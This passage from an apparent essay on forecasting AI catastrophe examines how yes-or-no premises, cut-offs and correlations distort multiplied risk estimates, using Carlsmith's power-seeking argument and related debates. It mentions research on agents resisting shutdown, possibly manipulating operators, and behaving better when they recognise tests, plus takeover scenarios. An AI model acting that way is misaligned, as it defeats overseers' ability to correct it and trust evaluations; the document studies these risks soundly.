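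The rise was gradual, and its steepness varied between models. Hägele and colleagues found something more like a threshold in a toy task, where they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The smaller networks followed the path up to a tipping point, then lost it and stopped making progress. That threshold was in competence, though, and had nothing to do with wrong goals.

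Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger models were less erratic on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 20, and a larger model has 1 and 4. Variance's share rises from 50% to 80%, even though both kinds of error are much smaller in the larger model. A very capable system could have a high share and still pursue a harmful goal effectively. The research team replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and agreed that some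 of their writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a separate problem: the main experiment doesn't settle its conclusion because it groups questions by how long models reason about them. Harder questions usually take longer, and difficulty could be what makes the answers vary. Hägele and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic but about as accurate. But a model might also reason for longer because it is already confused, so the extra reasoning may not be what makes its answers erratic.

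The experiment shows that a given model becomes less consistent on longer work. Even if the length causes this, it doesn't follow that deeper planners are more erratic, because a deeper planner is by definition one that stays consistent for longer.

### Why the results don't extend to catastrophe

Low rates of misbehaviour in today's models are compatible with risk that jumps as agency increases and with risk that rises gradually. If risk in the five-level example were zero up to level 4 and 30% at level 5, researchers would find nothing in any experiment on systems at levels 1 to 4. A gradual rise in small violations wouldn't rule out a jump either, because taking another team's credits and taking over a country differ in what they require and in what a system stands to lose if it fails.

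The experiments also leave out the goals that worry people most, which are harmful ones that a model acquired in training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents comply with a request to shut down while they are working on a task somebody gave them. A model with harmful goals might resist more. The test would also give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down.

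Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their study, because their questions had clear right answers and the goal in training was therefore essentially the same as the goal people intended. They worry that where the two goals differ, consistent error will dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what its training rewarded. That would reverse their main result in the cases most relevant to a takeover.

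Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested, but they couldn't detect unexpressed suspicions. Their tasks were short and had no irreversible consequences outside the test environment. The researchers warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in real use.

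### A jump at an unknown level

Suppose risk does jump from 0% to 30% at some level of planning depth, but the forecaster doesn't know which level. The forecaster gives a probability of 1/30 to level 2, 3/30 to level 3, 8/30 to level 4 and 18/30 to level 5. When the deepest planners are at level 4, the risk is 30% if the jump is at level 2, 3 or 4. The chance of that is 12/30, so the forecaster's risk estimate at level 4 is 12/30 × 30% = 12%.

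| Level reached | Chance that the jump is at or below this level | Forecaster's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1/30 | 1% |
| 3 | 4/30 | 4% |
| 4 | 12/30 | 12% |
| 5 | 30/30 | 30% |

These are exactly the risks in the original five-level example. In general, if the risk jumps from zero to h at an unknown level T, then

r(x) = h × P(T ≤ x)

The forecaster's risk at level x is the height of the jump multiplied by the probability that the jump occurs at or below x. This assumes that the level AI reaches is not evidence about T, the level where the jump occurs. If the forecaster's uncertainty about T is spread smoothly, the forecaster's risk curve is smooth even though the actual risk jumps at a single level.

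Two forecasters can therefore agree on all five risks, and on the total of 8.9%, even if one thinks that each level adds some risk and the other expects a jump but doesn't know where. If a study proved that level 4 planners lack whatever the jump requires, the second forecaster should lower the risk at level 4 from 12% to 0% and the total to 4.5%. The first forecaster doesn't believe in a jump, so the study would give them no reason to change their estimates unless they came to expect one.

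Knowing which level the jump is at could change the second forecaster's estimate a lot. With the original probabilities for the five levels, the total risk would be 27% if the jump were at level 2, 21% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and 4.5% at level 5. The 8.9% is the average of these four totals, weighted by the probability that the jump is at each level.

The second forecaster could avoid choosing a level by using the premise "the deepest planners reach the dangerous level, wherever it is". This has a probability of about 29.7% and a conditional risk of 30%, which multiply to the full 8.9%, leaving no risk below the cut-off. But measuring planning depth would not show whether the premise had come true. Anyone with the five-level scale could check the premise "the deepest planners are at level 4 or above", but there is only an 8 in 30 chance that the risk jumps at level 4.

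## Requiring several properties and multiplying several premises

Carlsmith's first premise requires a system to have three properties at once, so it needs three cut-offs. Each discards information, just as a single cut-off on planning depth does. Requiring all three adds another problem, because a very high degree of one property can't make up for a slightly low degree of another. Multiplying several premises causes a related loss, because each later premise is conditional only on a "yes" to the one before, whatever the degree behind that answer.

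### Strong on two properties, just short on the third

Suppose a forecaster scores capability, planning and strategic awareness from 0 to 1 and requires at least 0.5 on each. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45 fails, while a system with 0.55 on all three passes. If risk is proportional to the product of the scores, the system that fails is more than twice as dangerous as the one that passes.

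| If risk depends on | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 (fails) | Scores 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 (passes) |
|---|---|---|
| The product of the scores | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| The average score | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| The lowest score | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The pass rule ranks the two systems correctly only if risk depends on the lowest score, because "at least 0.5 on every property" means the same as "a lowest score of at least 0.5". Requiring every property on a list therefore assumes that a system's weakest property limits how dangerous it can be.

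For extreme cases this is reasonable. A system with no strategic awareness at all can't deliberately seek power, however capable it is, and the product rule agrees, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The two rules disagree about systems with a fair amount of everything. A system that plans superbly but has only a rough idea of what power would bring might work out the rest as it goes along, in which case its planning compensates for its awareness. (Multiplying the scores also assumes that they have a meaningful zero and equal units, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels don't.)

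In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares avoided the problem by replacing Carlsmith's three conditions with a single broader concept, roughly AI systems that can carry out chains of thought long and deep enough to reach technologies such as nanomachines. He also set a much lower bar for planning. In his view, any system that can design something with a specific effect in the real world must already be focusing on consequences, which he would call planning. By his standard, the system with 0.45 for awareness is clearly one to worry about. He acknowledged that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith might come from their different concepts.

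### Properties spread over people and machines

The properties can be spread across more than one system. For example, an organisation might have an AI that scores 0.9 for capability, 0.9 for planning and 0.2 for strategic awareness, directed by people who score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Neither passes all three cut-offs, and the product is 0.16 for each. If the people supply the strategic awareness and the AI supplies the capability and planning, the organisation as a whole could score 0.9 on all three, for a product of 0.73. That is an upper limit, because people are slow and someone has to notice each time strategic judgement is needed.

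Carlsmith deliberately leaves out such organisations. He counts agents made up largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human, and his estimate excludes futures in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. That is a sensible way to limit the topic, but a reader told that "no APS system exists" may infer that no dangerous combination exists, which the premise doesn't support.

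A combination can also consist entirely of machines, as in an example Carlsmith described to Soares. System A's single, short-term aim is to design a nanomachine that system B will rate highly. System B predicts whether a design would work, and people build the winning design. System A can affect the world through what they build, but it isn't choosing designs for their usefulness in taking over. Soares replied that if system A can produce plans that work, it is at least close to being dangerous, and that anyone who has reliably given it such a limited aim has already solved the hard part of making AI safe.

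They disagree about whether dividing up the work removes the motive to seek power. Even if it does, people could still misuse the designs. A forecaster who wants to count that risk can estimate it separately or score the whole organisation, much as Jenner and Treutlein treat an AI and the people who follow its advice as one system.

### How correlation changes the answer

If a system must have every property to pass, its probability of passing also depends on how strongly the properties are correlated. Suppose each of three properties has a 50% chance of reaching its cut-off. If they are independent, the probability that all three do is 12.5%. If the degrees to which the system has them follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the probability is about 35%.

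1. For two properties with correlation ρ, each with an even chance of passing, the probability that both pass is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, with the arcsine in radians. For ρ = 0.8 this is 39.8%.
2. Each cut-off is at the median and the distribution is symmetrical, so the probability that all three pass, P₃, equals the probability that all three fail.
3. The probability that at least one passes is 3 × 50% − 3 × 39.8% + P₃. All three fail in the remaining cases, so P₃ = 1 − (150% − 119.3% + P₃), which gives P₃ = 34.6%.

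A forecaster who uses the chain rule correctly gets the same answer from rising conditional probabilities. The first property has a 50% chance of passing, the second has an 80% chance if the first passes, and the third has an 87% chance if the first two pass. Someone who uses 50% for all three has assumed independence, perhaps without meaning to.

Correlation lowers the probability that at least one of the properties passes, from 87.5% under independence to 65% at a correlation of 0.8. An argument that requires only one of several things to happen is therefore weaker when they tend to happen together.

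The 0.8 is invented, and a forecaster may have no idea what the real correlation is. The probability that all the properties pass still has limits that hold whatever the dependence. It can't exceed the smallest of the separate probabilities, and for n properties it can't fall below their sum minus (n − 1), or below zero:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all pass) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The lower limit is the worst case, in which no two properties fail in the same future. For three properties at 50%, the limits are 0% and 50%, a range too wide to be much use. For probabilities of 90%, 85% and 85%, they are 60% and 85%, and assuming independence gives 65%. Dependence therefore matters most when the separate probabilities are middling, as they tend to be when people are unsure.

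### How a lost degree affects later premises

The premises in a list can also be correlated, because the same degree of agency affects several of them. To see how a cut-off affects later premises, we can split the risk at each level of the five-level example into the chance that the deepest planners seek power in ways nobody intended and the chance that people fail to stop them if they do.

| Level | Probability of the level | Planners seek power | People fail to stop them | Risk at that level |
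|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 5 | 15% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

With a cut-off at level 3, the pass probability is 70%. The forecaster needs one number for each of the two later premises and might use the averages over levels 3 to 5, which are 30% for seeking power and 35.7% for failing to stop it. The product is 70% × 30% × 35.7% = 7.5%, but the risks at levels 3, 4 and 5 add up to 1.2 + 3.0 + 4.5 = 8.7 percentage points.

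The 35.7% is wrong because its weights are the probabilities of the levels without assuming that the planners seek power. Deeper planners seek power more often, so this assumption makes the higher levels more likely. Among futures that pass the cut-off, the share at level 5 should rise from 21% to 36%, and the share at level 3 should fall from 43% to 29%. With these shares, people fail to stop the planners 41.4% of the time, and 70% × 30% × 41.4% gives the correct 8.7%.

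The general rule is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

Here a and b are the probabilities of the two later premises at each level. Their covariance is positive when both tend to be high at the same levels. At or above level 3 it is 0.017, and 70% of that is the missing 1.2 percentage points. The covariance could also be negative. If deep planners frightened people into building much better defences, the chance of failing to stop them might fall as the chance of their seeking power rose. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the risk.

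Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem:

| Cut-off | Product of averages | Lost by averaging | Lost below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 6.9% | 2.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Level 3 | 7.5% | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Level 4 | 7.1% | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Level 5 | 4.5% | 0.0 points | 4.4 points |

Every row is below the full 8.9%. A low cut-off groups very different planners together, so averaging loses more of the risk, while a high cut-off makes the group more uniform but leaves more of the risk outside it.

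Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents know this error well. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls its cause "state of knowledge correlation". Two identical pumps have the same unknown failure rate, so if one is worse than expected, the other probably is too. Suppose the chance that a pump of this type fails when needed is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability. The average is 10%, and multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that both pumps fail. The correct figure is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, or 1.81%. The NRC warns that leaving out this correlation understates both the average risk and the uncertainty about it. The omission can also make an analyst discard a sequence of failures because it looks too unlikely to matter. The preferred remedy is to simulate the plant many times with the shared uncertainty included. For the pumps, this means drawing one failure rate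 in each run and using it for both.

Carlsmith's first premise turns the arrival date, as well as planning depth, into a yes-or-no question. Its cut-off, "by 2070", treats 2030 the same as 2069. Early arrival would leave less time for safety research, which should raise the probabilities of several later premises together. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, and Carlsmith, explaining his 40% for alignment difficulty, noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. A forecaster can check whether the single cut-off has distorted their total by estimating the early years separately. Somebody who gives APS systems a 15% chance of arriving by 2035, and catastrophe a 35% chance if they do, has a total of 5.25% before counting any later arrival. If the probabilities of the same person's six premises multiply to 5.1%, at least one of their estimates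 has to change.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics of long lists of premises have a name for estimates that come out too low in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it the multiple stage fallacy. His main example was an article by the statistician Nate Silver about the six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, which Trump then won. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three charges, which are roughly these:

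- People don't condition enough on the earlier stages. Even those who try to imagine that Trump has won the first four change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen.
- People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so not every stage has to happen.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can push the product for anything towards zero. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

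These criticisms concern the numbers people assign to the factors and the outcomes that the list of stages doesn't cover. They don't challenge the chain rule, which is a theorem. If every factor is the right conditional probability, the product equals the probability that all the stages happen, regardless of the number of stages.

Yes-or-no premises help to explain why multiplied estimates are criticised for conditioning too little and for leaving out other routes to catastrophe. In the five-level example with a cut-off at level 3, averaging loses 1.2 points because the forecaster has conditioned too little. Another 0.2 points are lost because the levels below the cut-off are another route to the same catastrophe. The forecaster knows the right probabilities at every level, and has no bias against extreme numbers and no wish to make the risk look small. They lose the 1.4 points only because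 they drop the levels.

Yudkowsky's examples also included Kaufman's estimate of his own chance of being revived after cryonic preservation (freezing a body in the hope that future technology can restore it), which Kaufman had made by listing everything that could go wrong. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered the other routes to revival and found them negligible. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up.

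He conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully take in what they would imply. An early version of his list also had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, though he later corrected this.

More generally, Kaufman defended multiplying stages as a good way to make predictions. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. It is less helpful to someone forecasting AI catastrophe, who can't count how many cases reach each step as a business can. Customers who reach the last page are keener than those who dropped out, so the rate measured there already includes the correction from 35.7% to 41.4%. Someone estimating the chance of stopping a power-seeking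 AI has to make that correction by judgment.

### Carlsmith and Soares on which side gets the "and"

Carlsmith knew about the criticism and cautioned that people may not update enough on earlier premises, that the answer may depend on the number of premises, and that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. He also warned that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. His three-premise version was a first attempt to reduce the effect of the number of premises, and possibly also the failure to update. He reworded both versions as ways for things to go well because people may give a low probability to whatever claim they are asked about, since doubt seems virtuous. All four versions give a probability of about 5% for catastrophe or 95% for avoiding it.

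That agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to make the numbers consistent. He said the exercise doesn't do much to remove bias, especially since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Soares was also dissatisfied, and worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the format. If people give about 50% to each of n premises because that feels suitably uncertain, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean. Soares thought the positive versions made no difference, because catastrophe still requires every premise to be true, so one false premise is enough for survival. Probabilities near 50% then push the chance of survival towards 63/64 for six premises or 7/8 for three.

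His remedy was to list the requirements for survival too. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which weren't his real estimates, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thought that framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, rather than as reaching a state where one is very unlikely, may bias estimates downwards.

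Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three of Soares's requirements are met. For instance, a moderately competent research community could solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. The 22.5% is therefore only part of the chance of survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is only part of the chance of catastrophe. The two figures can't both be close to the full probabilities, because a 22.5% chance of survival implies a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, not 5%. Listing the requirements for both survival and catastrophe is a good check because it forces a forecaster to look for the futures that each list leaves out.

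He also argued that some outcomes do require many separate things, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, and that forecasters should multiply the probabilities in those cases. In other cases, an underlying factor makes several premises true together, and a good argument should make that factor a premise. For example, if Trump's chances of winning depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that was and also allow for his winning without it.

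This is good advice, but the new premise will usually be another yes-or-no version of something graded. In the five-level example, the underlying factor is planning depth. Suppose the forecaster makes "level 4 or above" a premise and multiplies the averages separately above and below the cut-off. The two products, 7.1% and 1.1%, add up to 8.2%, which is closer to 8.9% than any single product in the table but still too low.

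Carlsmith suggested factors that might link his premises, including a fast take-off (a rapid rise in AI capability), general incompetence in civilisation's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". He saw little connection in the world itself between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives. Planning depth is another possible link. It affects how useful a system is, how hard it is to test and how hard it would be to stop, so it should link the incentives premise to the alignment and disempowerment premises.

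### Five stages in 2026

The same dispute took place in 2026 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%, a level of danger the blogger called insane to accept. The estimate has five stages:

| Stage | Chance that things go wrong |
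|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods don't work either | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that all three of Yudkowsky's criticisms apply to the estimate. The blogger had already answered that each stage was explicitly conditional on the earlier ones. The blogger also argued that in Silver's case, a candidate who got through three stages would very likely get through the rest, whereas a failure of ordinary training comes nowhere near guaranteeing that everybody dies. Harms accepted that reasoning in stages can be useful but argued that someone can intend to condition each stage on the earlier ones and still not do it enough.

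If ordinary training fails to align AI, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so the better methods in the second alignment stage should look less promising than before. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach fails 10% of the time if it is easy and 50% if it is hard. Each approach then fails 30% of the time on average, but the chance that both fail is 13%, not 9%, which raises the whole estimate from 2.6% to 3.7%. The blogger may already have allowed for this, since the second 30% is supposed to be conditional, but we can't tell from the number alone whether it is.

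Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as one rogue AI among many well-behaved ones, a gradual loss of human influence, and misuse by people. The blogger had separately given misuse an 8% chance, three times the estimate for misaligned AI. That 8% includes the kind of human and machine combination that Carlsmith's premises exclude.

Harms applied the argument from many steps to the optimistic side as well. For a near miss to save the world, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% for each step, the chance of success is 33%, well below the blogger's 60%, and the total estimate of doom becomes 4.4%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objected that if doom requires many things to happen, avoiding it requires only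 one of them not to. This is true of the five stages leading to doom as a whole, but each way of avoiding doom can have several requirements of its own, so the objection doesn't justify the 60%.

Listing alternatives can also inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky identified. If somebody names 20 independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-looking 5%, the chance of at least one is 64%. In a similar example from Harms, a person assigns a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable for a year they know nothing about. This implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

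### Hidden degrees or reluctance to be extreme

An estimate can be too low because yes-or-no premises hide differences of degree, or because the forecaster avoids extreme numbers. These errors need different corrections, and they behave differently as the list of premises gets longer. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any premise can give at most 26% to a claim with six premises and at most 1.2% to one with twenty, even if the claim is certain. This maximum approaches zero as more premises are added.

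In the five-level example, hidden degrees can't drive the estimate towards zero as premises are added. With the cut-off at level 3, the true figure is 8.7%, and the two averaged premises give 7.5%. If the forecaster splits the risk at each level equally among six premises and averages each premise over levels 3 to 5, the result is 6.7%. However the forecaster divides the risk, and among however many premises, the product can't fall below 6.4%, which is the 70% pass probability multiplied by the geometric mean of the risks at levels 3, 4 and 5. This is because the ordinary average of each premise's probabilities is never lower than their geometric mean, and the premises' geometric means multiply to the geometric mean of the whole risk. The limit is much lower if the group includes levels with almost no risk. When adding premises keeps driving an estimate towards zero, the cause is therefore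 more likely to be reluctance to give high probabilities.

Soares's figures show reluctance on a small scale. With three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. With six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or about 69%, and he suspected that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy. Hidden degrees can't explain much of the drop from 77% to 69%, because numbers so close to 100% leave little room for variation between levels. Rounding explains more of it. Two premises that should multiply to 95% need about 97.5% each, but he chose the six numbers to the nearest 5%. He gave both premises 95%, which brought their product down to about 90%.

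Forecasters can check for hidden degrees by estimating every premise at each level and seeing whether the total changes. They can check for reluctance by merging two premises and making a new estimate of the combination, or by comparing the product with a direct estimate of the outcome, as later forecasters of Carlsmith's premises did.

Two people's estimates can be far apart even if neither error is large. Suppose Carlsmith's last five credences were conditional on APS systems being feasible but not on one another. Correlation between the premises could then make his estimate much too low. But the probability that all five are true still couldn't exceed the smallest of the five credences, 40%. Multiplying by his 65% for the first premise gives at most 26%, plus whatever comes from routes outside the list. Soares's three premises multiply to 77%, so he and Carlsmith would disagree about the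 premises themselves even if Carlsmith's were as strongly correlated as possible.

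## Setting probabilities once a cut-off is stipulated

In the river example, the 30% chance of reaching four metres isn't arbitrary, even though the mark could just as well have been five metres. Somebody with a view about how high the river will rise this spring already has a probability for four metres, another for five and another for 4.37, and choosing a mark only settles which one to report.

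A stipulated cut-off, one fixed by decision and stated precisely, works the same way for planning depth. In the five-level example, the pass probability is 40% with the cut-off at level 4. Lowering the cut-off to level 3 adds that level's 30%, raising the probability to 70%. The forecaster can make this change without learning or deciding anything new about AI.

Even with a stipulated cut-off, a pass probability can be unreliable. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate of the overall risk moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. A better choice of cut-off wouldn't have removed that instability, because it was in his beliefs about AI.

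### Estimating the distribution first

Decision analysts, who help people make important choices under uncertainty, have long had a procedure for getting a whole probability distribution out of an expert. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a description of it by Spetzler and Staël von Holstein. After some preparation, the interview goes roughly like this:

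1. The interviewer asks for the highest and lowest plausible values, then for scenarios that could lead to values outside that range. This is meant to widen the range, because people tend to stay too close to a central value.
2. The interviewer names a value and shows the expert a wheel with a red sector and a blue one. The expert can bet that the quantity will be no higher than the value, or that the wheel's pointer will land on red. The interviewer resizes the red sector until the expert has no preference. Red's share of the wheel is then the expert's probability.
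3. After repeating this for other values, the interviewer plots the answers and fits a curve.
4. The interviewer checks the curve by offering pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right.

The curve gives the probability that the quantity will be at or below any chosen value. For a quantity measured in hours, the pass probability is 1 minus the height of the curve at the cut-off.

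Spetzler and Staël von Holstein warn against starting with a value that seems significant to the expert, because the expert will anchor on it. A cut-off from a well-known argument is such a value, so it is safer to estimate the distribution first and apply the cut-off afterwards.

### The clarity test

A forecaster can derive the probability of passing only if the premise states clearly what counts as passing. Decision analysts check this with the clarity test, which *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) describes as imagining a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future with certainty, and asking whether the clairvoyant could say if the event happened. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein add that the clairvoyant must be able to answer without asking for clarification. The clairvoyant makes no judgement calls and, according to *Decision Flexibility* (2013), can answer only "unambiguous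 questions of fact".

"The system has strategic awareness" fails this test. Carlsmith takes this to mean that the system could answer questions about power roughly as well as humans can, and that it uses the same knowledge when it plans. A clairvoyant would know every answer that AI systems will ever give, but would still need to ask the questions in the table. The table compares Carlsmith's wording with an invented version that leaves none of them open.

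| What the clairvoyant would ask | Loose version | Tightened version |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems count, and by when? | "The system" | Any AI system on sale to the public before midnight UTC at the end of 31 December 2030 |
| Which questions? | Questions such as what more computing power would bring | A fixed set of 200 questions, with an answer key, about gaining and losing computing power, money and legal authority |
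| As well as whom? | Humans | The median score of 100 data-centre managers who took the same test in 2027 |
| How close is close enough? | "About as well" | At least that median |
| What counts as using the knowledge in plans? | Not stated | In at least 40 of 50 pairs of tasks, the system requests extra computing power in the task where it would help and not in the one where it wouldn't |

Small differences in wording matter in such a definition. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that reviews forecasting questions before a tournament. The agent must check whether each deadline has a year and a time zone, and whether a cut-off of 50% means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".

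The 40 pairs in the tightened version are as arbitrary as the four metres. Someone who preferred 45 would assign a slightly lower pass probability but would have no reason to think that choosing 40 was a mistake. The loose version has no single pass probability, so unsettled wording needs separate treatment.

### Three rules for moving the line

Once the cut-off is explicit, a forecaster can move it and check whether the numbers still fit together. Three rules apply, whether or not people obey them in practice:

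1. A stricter cut-off can't be likelier to be met than a looser one.
2. Whenever the cut-off moves, the forecaster must estimate the conditional risk again.
3. The passing risk (the pass probability times the conditional risk) plus the risk below the cut-off must give the same total for every cut-off.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) illustrates the rule about stricter cut-offs with an election. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. AI forecasters often break this rule when they answer the two questions separately.

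A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from any forecaster who breaks the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives level 4 or above a 40% chance and level 5 a 45% chance, and will trade $1 tickets on each at those prices. A bettor who buys the level 4 ticket for 40 cents and sells the forecaster a level 5 ticket for 45 cents is 5 cents ahead. If AI reaches level 5, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it stops at level 4, the bettor gains another dollar. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is.

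One cut-off is stricter than another only if everything that meets it also meets the other. Neither an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours nor a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours is stricter than the other. A model with horizons of 4 hours at 80% and 40 hours at 50% meets only the 16-hour cut-off, while one with horizons of 9 hours at 80% and 12 hours at 50% meets only the 8-hour cut-off. A forecaster can therefore assign the higher probability to either cut-off without being inconsistent.

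The rule about totals has a two-line proof. Let C be the catastrophe, x the level of the deepest planners and c the cut-off:

P(C) = P(C and x ≥ c) + P(C and x < c)

P(C) = P(x ≥ c) × P(C | x ≥ c) + P(x < c) × P(C | x < c)

The first line is true because the deepest planners either reach the cut-off or don't. The second applies the chain rule to each part. Since c doesn't appear in P(C), moving the cut-off can't change the total. It can only move risk from one part to the other, as it does in the five-level example:

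| Cut-off | Pass probability | Conditional risk | Passing risk | Risk below the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 90% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Level 3 | 70% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Level 4 | 40% | 18.75% | 7.5% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Level 5 | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 8.9% |

The passing risk falls by almost half from the top row to the bottom, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. Someone who reports only the passing risk will therefore seem more optimistic under a stricter definition, even if their arithmetic is correct.

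### Keeping the old conditional risk

The usual mistake is to change the pass probability and leave the conditional risk alone. A forecaster who starts at level 4, moves the line and keeps the 18.75% will get these results:

| Cut-off | Calculation | Result | Correct passing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 90% × 18.75% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| Level 3 | 70% × 18.75% | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| Level 4 | 40% × 18.75% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
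| Level 5 | 15% × 18.75% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The highest result is six times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the definition. The error is easy to catch at levels 2 and 3, because no part of the risk can exceed the total of 8.9%. At level 5, the 2.8% looks possible, and to find the mistake the forecaster has to add the 4.4% from levels 1 to 4 and notice that the sum is 7.2% instead of 8.9%.

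Carlsmith's report makes it easy to change a definition without revising the probabilities that depend on it. He tells readers who want more precise definitions to use them, since his discussion "doesn't depend heavily on the details", and he invites them to substitute a different milestone of AI progress in the first premise. His arguments may well still hold after the substitution, but all five later credences would need new estimates.

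When the totals disagree, the rules don't show which number is wrong. Research on AI forecasters suggests that spreading the difference over all the numbers achieves little. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions did not make it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had more success with forecasts from GPT-5.1. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together, which reduced the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) by 9.3%. Making the forecasts consistent by calculation alone reduced it by 2.8%. A person whose totals don't match should probably also go back to the reasons for each number.

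### When a stricter line means a higher conditional risk

In the example, the conditional risk rises every time the cut-off does. Raising the cut-off removes some levels from the group that passes. The old conditional risk was a weighted average of the risk in the removed levels and the risk in the remaining ones, while the new one is the average risk in the remaining levels alone. The conditional risk therefore rises exactly when the removed levels have a lower average risk than those that remain. Moving the cut-off from level 4 to level 5 removes futures with a 12% risk and leaves futures with a 30% risk, so the conditional risk rises from 18.75% to 30%.

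If the risk curve never falls as planning gets deeper, a can't be greater than b, and a stricter cut-off can't lower the conditional risk. It may leave the risk unchanged, for example if levels 4 and 5 were equally dangerous.

The curve could also fall. Level 5 planners might alarm governments into imposing controls that nobody would accept for level 4. If that cut the risk at level 5 from 30% to 5%, the conditional risk would be 9.4% with the cut-off at level 4 and 5% with the cut-off at level 5. The total would fall to about 5.2%, but it would still be the same for every cut-off.

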